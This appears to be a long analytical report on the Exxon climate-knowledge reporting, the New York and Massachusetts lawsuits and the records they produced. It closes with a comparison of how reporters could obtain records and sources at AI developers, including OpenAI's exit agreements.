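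The attorneys general had made this argument easier to make. On 29 March 2016, Schneiderman appeared with former vice president Al Gore and attorneys general from other states to announce what his press release called a historic effort to combat climate change. When investigators announce a political purpose before seeing the evidence, critics can more easily accuse them of starting with that purpose. The judge in the New York trial later described some of Schneiderman's statements as politically motivated.

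The federal suit failed, but it lasted almost six years. A judge in New York, where the case had moved, dismissed it in March 2018, and ExxonMobil appealed. In December 2019, after the New York trial ended, Eisman (2019), a lawyer for New York, asked the appeals court to dismiss the company's claims against the state as moot or uphold the earlier ruling. In March 2022, the court found the New York claims moot and upheld the dismissal of the claims against Massachusetts. Meanwhile, the highest court in Massachusetts had ruled in April 2018 that the company must comply with the state's demand, two years after Healey issued it.

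The investigations also met opposition in Congress. In May 2016 Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, wrote to all 17 attorneys general and eight campaign groups and funders. He accused them of a coordinated effort to deprive companies and scientists of their First Amendment rights and demanded their correspondence about any climate investigation. The groups refused twice, and Smith then issued subpoenas to Schneiderman, Healey and all eight groups.

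The recipients included the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had helped organise the La Jolla workshop, and the Rockefeller Family Fund, which had helped pay for the Columbia reporting. Smith was using subpoenas against ExxonMobil's critics, as the attorneys general had against the company. He did not subpoena the reporters, but a legislator sympathetic to the company under investigation may also demand emails from anyone who funds or assists this kind of work.

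### Why New York's case became one about accounting

New York sued ExxonMobil on 24 October 2018. The allegations concerned what the company had told investors between late 2013 and 2016 about managing the risks of climate regulation, according to *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (Ostrager, 2019), the judge's decision after the trial. That is a different subject from the reporters' story, although the complaint sounded similar in alleging a "longstanding fraudulent scheme" approved at the highest levels of the company.

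Most of the disputed statements were in two reports that ExxonMobil published on 31 March 2014. It had agreed to write them in exchange for shareholders withdrawing two proposals. The company told the public that it allowed for future climate policies by assuming a cost for each ton of carbon dioxide, rising to about $80 in rich countries by 2040. A separate planning team set the greenhouse gas costs that managers could include when evaluating particular projects, and an internal guide listed them. The state argued that the public statements misrepresented the company's practice.

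This change of subject was largely due to the law. The Martin Act, New York's main securities fraud statute, covers deception in connection with the sale of securities, and the state must show that a misstatement would have mattered to a reasonable investor. The early memos were evidence of what managers had learned in 1982, but they could hardly prove that an investor in 2014 had been misled about project costs. The subpoena also gave the state recent planning files, which the reporters had not had and which suited a claim about investors much better.

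The case narrowed again at the end of the trial. Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Beats New York's Climate-Change Accounting Case* reported that the state dropped its two most damaging claims, both for fraud, without explaining why. Unlike the two remaining claims, these required proof that the company had meant to deceive and that investors had relied on what it said.

The state lost those claims as well. On 10 December 2019, after a twelve-day trial with 18 witnesses, Ostrager ruled that it had failed to prove any material misrepresentation. He found no evidence that the 2014 reports had affected the market or that analysts had paid attention to them. The state had sought up to $1.6 billion. *New York AG's Martin Act Claims Fail in ExxonMobil Case* (2019), a memorandum from the law firm Cahill, called the suit the first climate fraud case to go to trial. Legal Newsline reported that Letitia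 James, by then attorney general, still maintained that her office had shown the company's statements to be false and misleading.

ExxonMobil could fairly say the ruling vindicated it on the charge the state brought. The state had investigated and taken discovery for three and a half years, and the company had produced millions of pages and dozens of witnesses. If that material contained clear proof of investor fraud, the state should have found it. But the ruling did not decide whether Exxon had misled the public about climate science in the 1990s. Ostrager wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

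At the trial, the state's lawyers also questioned ExxonMobil's former head of investor relations as a hostile witness and made public scores of internal models and memos, which the reporters could not have done. The documents were a tiny part of what the company had handed over, and they mostly concerned its investment decisions. Glantz had warned at La Jolla that unless lawyers treated publication as a goal separate from winning the case, the most valuable documents would probably stay private.

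### Eleven years of litigation

The table shows the number of years since 16 September 2015, when Inside Climate News published its first article. The table also includes the congressional inquiry that later produced the most revealing records.

| Step | Date | Years after the first article |
|---|---|---|
| New York subpoena becomes public | 5 November 2015 | 0.1 |
| Massachusetts issues its demand | April 2016 | 0.6 |
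| SEC inquiry begins | August 2016 | 0.9 |
| New York sues | 24 October 2018 | 3.1 |
| New York trial begins; Massachusetts sues | October 2019 | 4.1 |
| New York loses | 10 December 2019 | 4.2 |
| House committee subpoenas ExxonMobil and others | November 2021 | 6.1 |
| Democrats in Congress report on those records | April 2024 | 8.6 |
| US Supreme Court hears *Suncor v. Boulder* | 5 October 2026 | 11.1 |
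| Trial date for the Washington tribes | February 2028 | 12.4 |

Officials were quick to ask for documents, but the courts took years to rule. The clearest example is Massachusetts, whose suit against ExxonMobil was still in discovery in 2026, ten years after the state first demanded records. The suit accuses the company of deceiving both consumers and investors, so it is closer to the reporters' subject than New York's was.

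The Boulder case will affect most of the other cases. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, in 2018. They allege that the companies marketed fossil fuels deceptively, and want them to help pay for the local costs of heat, wildfires and other effects of climate change. Eight years later the case is still in its early stages, because the two sides have been arguing about whether federal law bars it.

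CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* described the 5 October 2026 argument. The companies' lawyer said states cannot regulate conduct outside their borders, and warned that 90,000 municipalities could bring similar claims. Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly said the court had treated interstate pollution as a federal matter since 1972. Boulder's lawyer answered that its complaint was about deception and production, and that the companies could keep selling as much fuel as properly informed customers would buy. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case to the state lawsuits over tobacco and opioids, which courts had allowed to proceed.

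The Supreme Court had not ruled by 7 October, and CBS News expected a decision by summer 2027. Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part, so the other eight justices could split evenly, which would leave Colorado's ruling for Boulder in place. They could also decide that they don't have jurisdiction yet. The outcome could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). If the companies win on broad grounds, many of these plaintiffs may never reach discovery.

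In another case, the Makah and Shoalwater Bay tribes in Washington State sued ExxonMobil and other oil companies in December 2023. The trial is set for February 2028.

The cautious lawyers at La Jolla were right about at least one of the risks. The litigation has prompted Smith's subpoenas and, in September 2026, bills from Republicans in Congress to protect fossil fuel companies from climate lawsuits. Eubanks was also partly right, because New York lost its case but still put internal papers on the public record.

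### Shapira's "law as source"

Reporters who investigate companies often start with lawsuits, but the Exxon reporting reversed that order. In *Law as Source*, Shapira (2018) set out to measure how much journalists rely on the legal system for information by examining the 25 projects that won the Pulitzer Prize for Investigative Reporting between 1995 and 2015. Legal sources included court files, depositions, regulators' reports and documents released under freedom of information laws. He called their role strong if the story would have been significantly different, or might not have appeared, without them.

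By this measure, legal sources played some part in 23 of the 25 projects and a strong part in 13. Two people coded the projects. Shapira also asked the winners for their own assessments, and most gave legal sources at least as much weight as he had. Prizewinning work is not typical, but he thought his sample probably understated journalists' reliance on legal sources, because prize juries favour reporters who dig up their own material.

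The pattern was stronger for business. Of the six winning projects about private companies, five relied strongly on litigation or regulators. Shapira's interviewees gave several reasons. Companies rarely inform on their rivals as politicians do, corporate employees are less likely than officials to leak, and freedom of information laws do not cover private firms. One interviewee, Steve Coll of Columbia, said litigation was the first thing on his slides when he taught students about investigating companies.

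Neither Coll's own Exxon project nor the Inside Climate News series followed that lesson. Both used some official records, such as the record of a 1980 congressional hearing that led reporters to Henry Shaw, but no lawsuit or regulator had forced the release of the internal memos. The Exxon work therefore resembles the one exception Shapira found among the business stories, an investigation of bribery by Walmart in Mexico that relied on whistleblowers, internal documents and planning records.

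This does little to weaken Shapira's general finding, because the obstacles he identified were unusually weak in Exxon's case. The company's retired scientists were willing to talk about work they were proud of, and ExxonMobil and Imperial Oil had given their old papers to public institutions. A reporter investigating a company without such former staff or archives would probably need the courts, as most of the prizewinners did.

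The Exxon case extends Shapira's brief discussion of how reporting can, in turn, improve law enforcement. He suggested that journalists can tell regulators something new or push reluctant ones to act, and cited Ida Tarbell's exposé of Standard Oil, ExxonMobil's corporate ancestor, after which the attorney general moved to break up the company. Tarbell had drawn heavily on earlier legal proceedings. The Exxon reporters prompted subpoenas without that help, which shows that journalism can lead to legal action without first relying on it.

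New York's defeat shows how limited that influence can be. Officials adopted the reporters' suspicions but had to turn them into claims that their statutes covered, which in New York meant a trial about carbon costs. Shapira also argued that the legal system is better at producing new information, while the press is better at interpreting and spreading it. In 2015 the reporters did both, but they could not obtain the executives' own emails and drafts, which became public only after the House committee issued subpoenas in 2021.

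## What the reporting missed, judged by records obtained later

Neela Banerjee of Inside Climate News described the main gap in the reporting to Daley in 2016. She said earlier reporters and watchdog groups had documented how Exxon joined the Global Climate Coalition to fight limits on emissions, but her team had not found out who chose that approach, when or why, or what argument there had been inside the company.

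The Los Angeles Times' *How Exxon went from leader* attributed Exxon's change to a fear of expensive regulation, but the main documents it quoted, a manager's draft and a presentation, did not record a decision.

Since then, prosecutors, a House committee and the courts have made ExxonMobil hand over millions of pages. The public has seen only a small part of them, but that part answers some of Banerjee's questions and covers years that the 2015 articles barely touched.

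### A memo from the head of research

The most revealing of these records appeared in the Wall Street Journal in September 2023. *Inside Exxon's Strategy to Downplay Climate Change* (Matthews and Eaton, 2023) drew on material the company had given New York's attorney general. The reporters read only summaries of the documents that Exxon's lawyers had judged most significant, including executives' emails, board discussions and edits to speeches.

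One of the documents was a memo that Frank Sprow, then Exxon's head of corporate research, wrote a few months after James Hansen's June 1988 Senate testimony. Sprow warned colleagues that a worldwide agreement to act against the greenhouse effect could have "substantial negative impacts on Exxon". He wrote that any further greenhouse research in his division should therefore aim to protect the value of the company's oil, gas and coal and to preserve its business options.

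Sprow told the Journal that Exxon adopted the memo as policy. The company stopped most of its own climate research and paid universities and other organisations to do the work. Its corporate research division concentrated on "science to support our business".

This answers the research part of Banerjee's questions. Sprow proposed the change in 1988 to protect the business. Inside Climate News had found that Exxon cut its carbon dioxide research sharply in 1982. By Sprow's account, the company later changed the purpose of the research that remained.

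In February 1989, Duane LeVine advised the board that Exxon should "extend the science". The memo also makes that advice look less neutral, because the head of corporate research had recently told colleagues that research should protect the company's reserves.

Sprow was writing about research. Nothing the Journal quoted from his memo recommends misleading the public, and he did not mention advertising or lobbying. The claim that Exxon adopted the memo as policy rests on his own recollection about 35 years later. Nobody has published a record of who approved it or whether anyone objected.

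Sprow also said in the interview that he and Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive in the 1990s, accepted that the climate was changing but questioned how much of the change people were causing, and how fast and serious it would be. If that is right, Raymond may have meant what he said when he cast doubt on human responsibility, but his 1997 claim in Beijing that the earth had cooled would be harder to excuse. Sprow did not say, however, when the two of them held these views.

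The Journal needed the New York files to learn about the memo, but it could interview Sprow without a subpoena. He retired in 2005, so a reporter could have phoned him in 2015, though he would probably have told much less to one who did not know about the memo.

### Rex Tillerson in private

The other New York documents in the article date mostly from 2008 to 2015, when Rex Tillerson ran the company. In 2006, the year he took over, ExxonMobil said publicly for the first time that burning fossil fuels contributes to climate change. Tillerson had a reputation for bringing the company into line with the science.

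An email about a draft disclosure on carbon emissions is the strongest evidence against that reputation. After a 2011 meeting, Tillerson's chief of staff, William Colton, told colleagues that Tillerson wanted the words "weather extremes and storms" deleted. Colton explained that Tillerson thought even mentioning a possible link between climate change and weather might give the idea "more credibility than he would like".

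A claim of intent needs a named decision-maker and a reason. Colton supplied both, and the reason concerned what readers would believe. Tillerson may also have thought the link was weak, since scientists in 2011 were less certain about storms than about rising temperatures. Even so, the 2015 reporters had no document that tied a chief executive this closely to a decision about what to tell the public.

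Tillerson also tried to influence climate science itself. In 2011, scientists working for the IPCC warned of calamity if warming passed 4°C by 2100, their worst-case scenario. Tillerson told Haroon Kheshgi, a leading Exxon climate researcher, that the scenario was "not credible". In 2012, Kheshgi told colleagues that Tillerson wanted to engage with the panel to influence it as well as to gather information.

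Chris Field, who co-chaired one of the panel's working groups in those years, rejected Tillerson's criticism. He told the Journal that cuts in emissions were preventing the worst case but that the science behind it had held up. He also said that the IPCC's procedures guard against influence by any one company, and that the Exxon scientists he had dealt with were professional. The email is evidence of what Tillerson wanted, but not that he achieved it.

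The directors heard similar opinions. At a 2012 board meeting on climate science and policy, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former head of Nestlé, said that money and effort spent on climate change were "misplaced". In April 2015, after a presentation on climate science, Tillerson called the international target of limiting warming to 2°C "something magical" and asked, "Who is to say 2.5 is not good enough?" That December, ExxonMobil publicly supported the Paris Agreement, which aimed to keep warming well below 2°C.

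Some of the other documents are weaker than the article's framing suggests:

- In 2008, Gene Tunison, a manager of regulatory affairs, supported helping the American Petroleum Institute write a paper. Matthews and Eaton described its subject as uncertainty in climate science, but Tunison's own words were "uncertainty in measuring GHGs", meaning greenhouse gases. Measuring emissions accurately is a genuine technical problem.
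- Before a 2009 speech at an event hosted by Stanford, Tillerson crossed out a line that said oil, gas and coal would not meet all the world's needs to 2030, and added a passage that praised energy efficiency. Weeks earlier, a planning manager, Scott Nauman, had concluded that emissions would rise until 2030 despite efficiency gains. The edit made the speech more comfortable for an oil company, but efficiency can be the cheapest first step even if it is not enough.
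- In 2012, an Exxon researcher asked colleagues whether any sceptics' arguments were still credible and worth investigating. A careful scientist might ask the same thing.
- In June 2015, Tillerson wanted to know how well climate models accounted for volcanoes and forest fires. This could be a search for excuses, but it could also be an engineer's curiosity.

The 2015 reporters had found that Exxon accepted climate science in private while casting doubt on it in public. The New York files show the reverse under Tillerson, who doubted parts of the science in private while the company accepted the risk in public. They are therefore better evidence that ExxonMobil's public acceptance concealed how much he disagreed than that he secretly agreed with the scientists.

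ExxonMobil did not answer the Journal's detailed questions, and Tillerson declined to comment. Darren Woods, his successor, said the material "seems bad" when taken out of context, but that he had worked with some of the people and knew they meant well. A spokesperson told NHPR that the company had repeatedly acknowledged that climate change was real (*Exxon minimized climate change internally after conceding that fossil fuels cause it*, 2023).

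Readers cannot test Woods's complaint about context because they have seen only the short quotations in the Journal's article, not the full documents. In 2015, Inside Climate News posted the memos it relied on, so ExxonMobil's lawyers could point to sentences that critics had left out. The company could settle the question about Woods's complaint by releasing the emails.

Exxon's lawyers chose the documents for their legal importance, and the Journal's reporters then chose from the lawyers' summaries. The lawyers had far more files to choose from than the 2015 reporters did, but these selections still cannot show what most of Exxon's internal documents contained.

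### Algae, carbon capture and an Arctic paper

Massachusetts had much less success with its early demand for records. When the state sued in 2019, ExxonMobil said that in three years the attorney general had not interviewed a single employee or gathered one piece of evidence from the company, according to Legal Newsline's *While New York goes to trial, Massachusetts AG finally sues ExxonMobil*. One reason was that the company had spent two of those years fighting the demand in the state's courts. The lawsuit allowed Massachusetts to use discovery, and the results began to appear in 2026.

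The records came out because of a dispute over how much more the state could ask. ExxonMobil had asked the court to limit the coming depositions. *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'* (Manganis, 2026) reported that the company accused the state of a "massive fishing expedition" through hundreds of topics, some nearly 50 years old. To show that the topics were relevant, the state had to give the judge some of what it had already found. The Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2019) lists the state's opposition to the company's motion under 15 April 2026, but without the text. The fullest public description of the filing is an opinion article in Truthout, a left-wing news site, and the article strongly favours the plaintiffs.

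In 2009 ExxonMobil began a programme, since ended, to make low-carbon fuel from algae. The company later promoted a forecast that it would have the technical ability to produce 10,000 barrels a day by 2025. In a deposition, a lawyer asked Joseph Weissman, a scientist on the programme, about a press release on algae. He replied, "All the clauses in there are patently false. And I told them so."

Brulle, Franta and colleagues (2026) quote more of Weissman's testimony, from 5 August 2025, in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, which supports Boulder in its US Supreme Court case. They quote him as calling the production target "completely impossible to achieve" and the company's statement "misleading" and "irresponsible". The group includes Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, who counted the 187 documents, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which helped organise the 2012 La Jolla workshop.

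Reporters had already learned a good deal about Exxon's algae research without legal compulsion. *The Big Oil Firms Are Giving Up on Researching Algae Biofuels*, in The Nation, reported an Exxon spokesman's confirmation that the company had invested $350 million over 12 years, which he said was more than double what it had spent advertising the research. Every algae researcher the reporter spoke to said a real attempt to commercialise biofuels would cost several billion dollars. One of them was George Huber of the University of Wisconsin, whose biofuels research Exxon had funded for years.

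Outside experts could thus explain that the company was spending too little to reach its target, but only an insider could testify that he had told the company its statements were false, as Weissman did under oath. The published extracts of his testimony do not identify whom he meant by "them" or when he told them, and a claim that the company knew needs both details.

An internal memo in the same filing said that the company wanted consumers to believe it was "committed to helping solve climate change". The timing of the company's announcements makes the memo more damaging than it would be by itself, when it would mean little because most companies want the public to think well of them. Exxon's researchers warned in 2020 that, outside the laboratory, algae produced only a fraction of the oil they needed, according to Business Report's *ExxonMobil promoted a biofuels breakthrough despite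 internal doubts*. Sapp (2026) noted in *Exxon execs told investors in 2020 that algae was the future* that executives told investors about a week later that algae had potential. Both articles summarised another Wall Street Journal investigation.

Massachusetts also obtained an email about carbon capture, the technology for trapping carbon dioxide before it reaches the air. ExxonMobil's 2016 television advertising called the company "a leader in carbon capture". In the email, written in August 2017, senior scientific adviser Tim Barckholtz objected that the projects behind the claim, LaBarge and Gorgon, had "nothing to do with the technology" for capturing emissions from power plants and other big industrial sources. Brulle and colleagues cite the email by its file number in the lawsuit, so ExxonMobil can check the quotation.

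These extracts come from the company's opponents, who may have quoted selectively. Weissman testified under oath, but either side can still quote only the parts that help its case. His harshest remarks are on pages 156 and 157 of his transcript, and at least 155 other pages might qualify them. ExxonMobil has already complained about how the state questions witnesses. According to Legal Newsline, it accused a state lawyer of showing a witness a photograph of a petrol advertisement without the long disclaimer at the bottom.

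Truthout also presents a 1992 paper, *Climate Change Impacts on Northern Offshore Petroleum Operations*, as a revelation. The paper predicted thinner ice in the Beaufort Sea, which would make offshore operations "easier and less costly". The Los Angeles Times had already reported, from sources open to anybody, that Ken Croasdale said the same thing in a 1992 talk. The talk and the paper may well be the same work. The newspaper's report appeared in 2015, eleven years before the state's filing.

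### What Congress obtained

The House Oversight Committee began its inquiry in 2021, and its Democratic members released documents from 2022 onwards. In April 2024 they published a final report jointly with Democrats on the Senate Budget Committee. Most of the records that attracted attention concerned the period after 2015, so they contain little about how Exxon changed course in the 1980s.

The records obtained later are better evidence of how the company behaved after the articles appeared. An Exxon staff member privately accepted most of what Inside Climate News had reported while the company was publicly attacking the series. This is the best confirmation of the reporting from any inquiry, because the company had the most reason to find errors and could check its own files.

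The records also show that in 2019 ExxonMobil objected to a reference to the Paris Agreement in a statement by an industry group, the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative. Its staff feared that the wording could commit the company to lobbying for the agreement's goals. Avoiding such a commitment is legal and normal for a large company, but ExxonMobil had been telling the public since 2015 that it supported the agreement. Readers of those statements would not have guessed that it was reluctant to lobby for the agreement's goals.

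### The records compared

In the table, "produced" means that the company gave the record to officials or the other side in a lawsuit.

| Record | Period | People it shows | Claim it supports | Produced | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers behind the 2015 articles | 1977 to the early 2000s | Scientists and middle managers, with one presentation to the board | Knowledge | Not needed: former staff and archives supplied them | 2015 |
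| Sprow's memo | 1988 | Head of corporate research | Intent, about the purpose of research | 2015–2019 | 2023, as quotations |
| Emails about Tillerson, and his edits | 2008–2015 | Chief executive, his chief of staff, managers and scientists | Intent, about what to tell the public | 2015–2019 | 2023, as quotations |
| Notes of board meetings | 2012 and 2015 | Chief executive and one director | What those two men thought | 2015–2019 | 2023, as quotations |
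| Tillerson's "Wayne Tracker" emails | 2008–2015 | Chief executive | None so far | In part, by 2017 | 2017, when the account's existence became known |
| Congressional records | Mostly after 2015 | Communications and policy staff | Knowledge that the 2015 articles were largely right | 2021–2022 | 2022–2024 |
| Barckholtz's email | 2017 | Senior scientific adviser | Knowledge | After 2019 | By 2026 |
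| Weissman's deposition | The algae programme, from 2009 | Research scientist | Knowledge | 2025 | 2026, in extracts |
| Arctic paper | 1992 | Arctic specialists | Knowledge | After 2019 | Main finding in 2015, paper in 2026 |

The reporting was strongest on the early years and on scientists. The compelled records mostly show more senior people, or people who would have risked their jobs by talking to a journalist because their work was recent. These records also reached the public sooner after the events. Sprow's memo took 35 years to come out, but Barckholtz's email took at most nine.

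The largest gap is between these two groups. Raymond led the company from 1993 to 2005, when it published most of the advertisements that expressed doubt, and none of the compelled records in the table comes from those years. New York's lawsuit concerned what investors heard between 2013 and 2016, so the state's lawyers had little use for papers from the 1990s. Nobody has yet published a record showing who approved Joseph Carlson's draft "Exxon Position", or who at Exxon approved Randy Randol's part in the 1998 plan to promote uncertainty. Banerjee's question remains largely unanswered for the campaign. The Massachusetts depositions might answer it, if the court lets the state ask about events that long ago.

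The lawsuits also bear on the cherry-picking charge. ExxonMobil has had several cases in which it could use early memos that contradicted the ones in the 2015 articles, but its 2020 answer to Massachusetts relied on passages from documents the state had already quoted. Such memos may still exist.

### What needed only more time

Researchers made some of the later discoveries by continuing to search, often in places that had been open for decades, without needing legal power to compel disclosure.

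Researchers have since dated the industry's first warnings about 20 years earlier than the reporting did. Brulle and colleagues begin their history in 1959, when the physicist Edward Teller told oil industry leaders that burning fossil fuels would melt polar ice and flood coastal cities. A symposium volume printed his remarks in 1960. In 1965, Frank Ikard, president of the American Petroleum Institute (API), told its members that a presidential science committee had warned of significant climatic change by the end of the century. His speech is in the API's published proceedings. In 1968 and 1969, the Stanford Research Institute reported to the API that fossil fuels were the most likely cause of rising carbon dioxide. Its forecast of about 370 parts per million by 2000 was almost exactly right.

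The 2015 series started with James Black's 1977 briefing, so it missed a good deal of earlier history, including Frank Ikard's 1965 speech to the American Petroleum Institute. That speech shows what the association told its member companies, but not that a particular manager at Exxon was listening. Black's briefing is still better evidence about Exxon itself because its speaker and audience are known.

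Later records also showed what other oil companies had known. In 2018, the Dutch journalist Jelmer Mommers published a confidential Shell report on the greenhouse effect from 1988. In 2021, the historians Christophe Bonneuil, Pierre-Louis Choquet and Benjamin Franta used company archives and interviews to show that staff at the French company Total had read about the danger of warming in 1971. Inside Climate News had considered Shell at the start of its search, but with four reporters it could investigate only one company properly. The Columbia team also had access to the Calgary archive containing the Imperial Oil papers that campaigners finished putting online in 2020.

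In 2021, undercover reporters for Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism unit, recorded Keith McCoy, ExxonMobil's senior director of federal relations. He said the company had fought "aggressively" against some of the science and had used third-party "shadow groups". This kind of reporting required no subpoena and was already possible in 2015. ExxonMobil disowned his remarks. McCoy was speaking loosely to people he wanted to impress, and he gave no dates or names that would let a reader check his claims. Many newsrooms would refuse to obtain an interview by deception. Doing so would have been especially risky for the 2015 reporters, whom the company accused of hiding their purpose even though they had identified themselves.

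The remaining items could be obtained only through legal compulsion. A retired scientist might have kept a copy of Sprow's memo, but it is hard to imagine Colton volunteering an email about his chief executive's wishes, or Weissman describing his objections to a newspaper while his former employer was facing a lawsuit over them. The consulting firm McKinsey would also have refused a reporter's request for its notes of interviews with Exxon's lawyers about the risks the company faced. In April 2025, the Massachusetts court ordered it to hand over two documents, including those notes, from its work for Exxon in 2017 and 2019. The judge found that legal privilege did not cover the documents, because Exxon had not shown that its lawyers needed McKinsey's help to give advice.

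### Where compulsion failed

Some records disappeared despite the legal powers used to obtain the others. The best-known example involves an email account in the name of "Wayne Tracker". Tillerson, whose middle name is Wayne, used it from at least 2008 to 2015 for matters that included the risks of climate change. When New York's lawyers told the judge about the account in March 2017, ExxonMobil had given them about 60 emails from it without explaining whose it was. The company said it had set up the account so that Tillerson and other senior officials could communicate quickly and securely.

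ExxonMobil then disclosed that about a year of the account's emails, from September 2014 to September 2015, was missing. Its lawyers blamed automatic deletion, which the company had not switched off for the second account when it began preserving Tillerson's records. Some messages may survive in the recipients' files, and nothing public shows that anyone destroyed them deliberately. But the missing year covers most of the months in which the two newsrooms were reporting, and the April 2015 board meeting at which Tillerson questioned the 2°C target.

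Reporting had started the New York investigation, but much of what it found stayed out of public view. The surviving files included the documents that the Journal later described, which had no role in the case after the attorney general narrowed it and did not become public. The state had Sprow's memo by the 2019 trial, but readers learned of it only in 2023, from journalists. By then, lawyers for some of the places suing ExxonMobil were trying to obtain the same documents.

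Courts have also agreed in advance to keep discovery material confidential. In April 2022, the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2022) and ExxonMobil jointly proposed a protective order, partly to speed up the exchange of documents. Vermont is also suing oil companies over their statements to consumers, and the two sides were still arguing about the terms of such an order this spring (Vermont Superior Court, *State of Vermont v. Exxon Mobil Corporation et al*, 2026). An official who wants documents quickly may have to accept that the public will not see most of them.

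Congress had fewer such restrictions, but the committee's Democrats complained that the companies had withheld many records and blacked out parts of others. After Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, the committee's new majority did not continue the inquiry, so nobody could enforce the subpoenas.

Investigators lose witnesses to delay, as the reporters did. While ExxonMobil was appealing an early ruling in the Massachusetts case, the state asked permission to question certain people before the appeal ended. The state's *Reply in Support of the Commonwealth's Motion to Permit Depositions* described this as a modest request to preserve testimony for the trial. ExxonMobil opposed it. The state first demanded records in 2016, when a manager who had been 45 at the time of Sprow's memo would have been 73.

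Records a company is compelled to produce in one case can at least be obtained in another. According to the Climate Litigation Database, a court in Washington, DC, ordered ExxonMobil in May 2026 to give the city every document the company had produced in Massachusetts. The city is suing ExxonMobil under a consumer protection law. The order does not give reporters access to the documents.

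## Finding records and sources at an AI developer

The Exxon reporters were looking into events that were mostly 25 to 40 years old, and they depended on whatever papers and witnesses had survived. At an AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the events may be only months old, and witnesses remember them well. But many of those witnesses still work in the industry or own shares in the company, and the company still controls its files.

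### The Exxon sources compared

| Source | Exxon | An AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Deposited archives | ExxonMobil and Imperial Oil gave papers to public institutions | The companies are young and still use their files |
| Former staff | Mostly retired, with little to lose | Numerous and easy to trace, but often working for a rival or holding shares |
| Outside co-authors | Academics who shared the modelling and the tanker research | Academics, contract testers and evaluators, many of them under confidentiality agreements |
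| Government partners | Energy Department officials who exchanged letters with Exxon | Safety offices that receive reports from developers and keep some of them confidential |
| Published research | Peer-reviewed papers that named the scientists | Papers and safety reports that name many staff but omit details useful to competitors |
| The product | No help in showing what managers knew | Released models that outsiders can test |

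The biggest disadvantage for a reporter investigating an AI developer is the lack of archives. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in December 2015, the month the last of the Exxon articles appeared, so it has no old files to give to a university. A reporter therefore has to start with people's names, as Inside Climate News did.

Potential sources are easy to identify because AI researchers publish under their own names and often announce when they change jobs. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI as smart as a person, had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Like Exxon's retired scientists, they can describe their work without admitting wrongdoing. But some left because they thought the company was neglecting that work, and others joined its competitors. A reporter has to allow for grievances and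 commercial motives that Ed Garvey, who had left Exxon long before the 2015 reporting, was much less likely to have.

Outsiders who know about an AI developer's research are harder to approach than Michael MacCracken, who could talk freely about Exxon's. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, AI developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous abilities. These contractors have usually promised to keep the client's secrets. More outsiders may soon see inside these companies. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators embedded access to their systems that month. Whether reporters learn anything from these evaluators will depend on what the evaluators' contracts let them publish.

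Government files may also be less useful. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI systems, requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these summaries are confidential. A reporter could read the Energy Department's 1979 letter to Henry Shaw, but probably couldn't get these summaries through a public records request.

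Released models are a source with no counterpart in the Exxon story. A reporter can put thousands of questions to a model, compare the answers with the company's published claims, and let readers repeat the test. The company may alter or withdraw the model, so the reporter should record its version, the date, the settings and the full output. Such a test doesn't show what staff knew before the model's release, but it can suggest precise questions to ask former staff, as the paper on the *Esso Atlantic* did for Neela Banerjee.

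### Records that disappear and records that staff cannot keep

Exxon's scientists wrote memos on paper, and some took copies home. Staff at an AI developer do much of the same work in chat programs, which administrators can set to delete messages after a fixed period. ExxonMobil lost about a year of Rex Tillerson's emails to automatic deletion while it had a duty to preserve them. A company that expects no lawsuit may have no such duty, so messages about a decision could be deleted within months.

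Copying is also riskier than it was in 1982, because company systems can log who opened or downloaded a file. AI developers have a security reason for such monitoring, since a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would have the model itself. Information about training methods and computing capacity can be a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but this immunity doesn't cover telling a reporter.

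Reporters face less legal risk than their sources. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected broadcasters who aired an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because they played no part in the recording. A reporter who asks an employee to copy files may lose that protection.

Some records are never created. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days. The independent investigation into the allegations behind his dismissal produced no written report, according to Tech Brew, so neither a source nor a subpoena could supply one.

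### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Exxon's pensioners are not known to have faced a comparable threat.

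Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints his reply with extracts from both of Piper's stories. Vox published documents in the second story, including some with Altman's signature that gave the company broad power over employees' equity.

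Piper used the Exxon method on a small scale, comparing a public statement with internal papers. Altman's signature proves that he approved the documents, but not that he had read the relevant clauses, since chief executives sign many papers. It does make ignorance of those clauses harder to excuse.

The company then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

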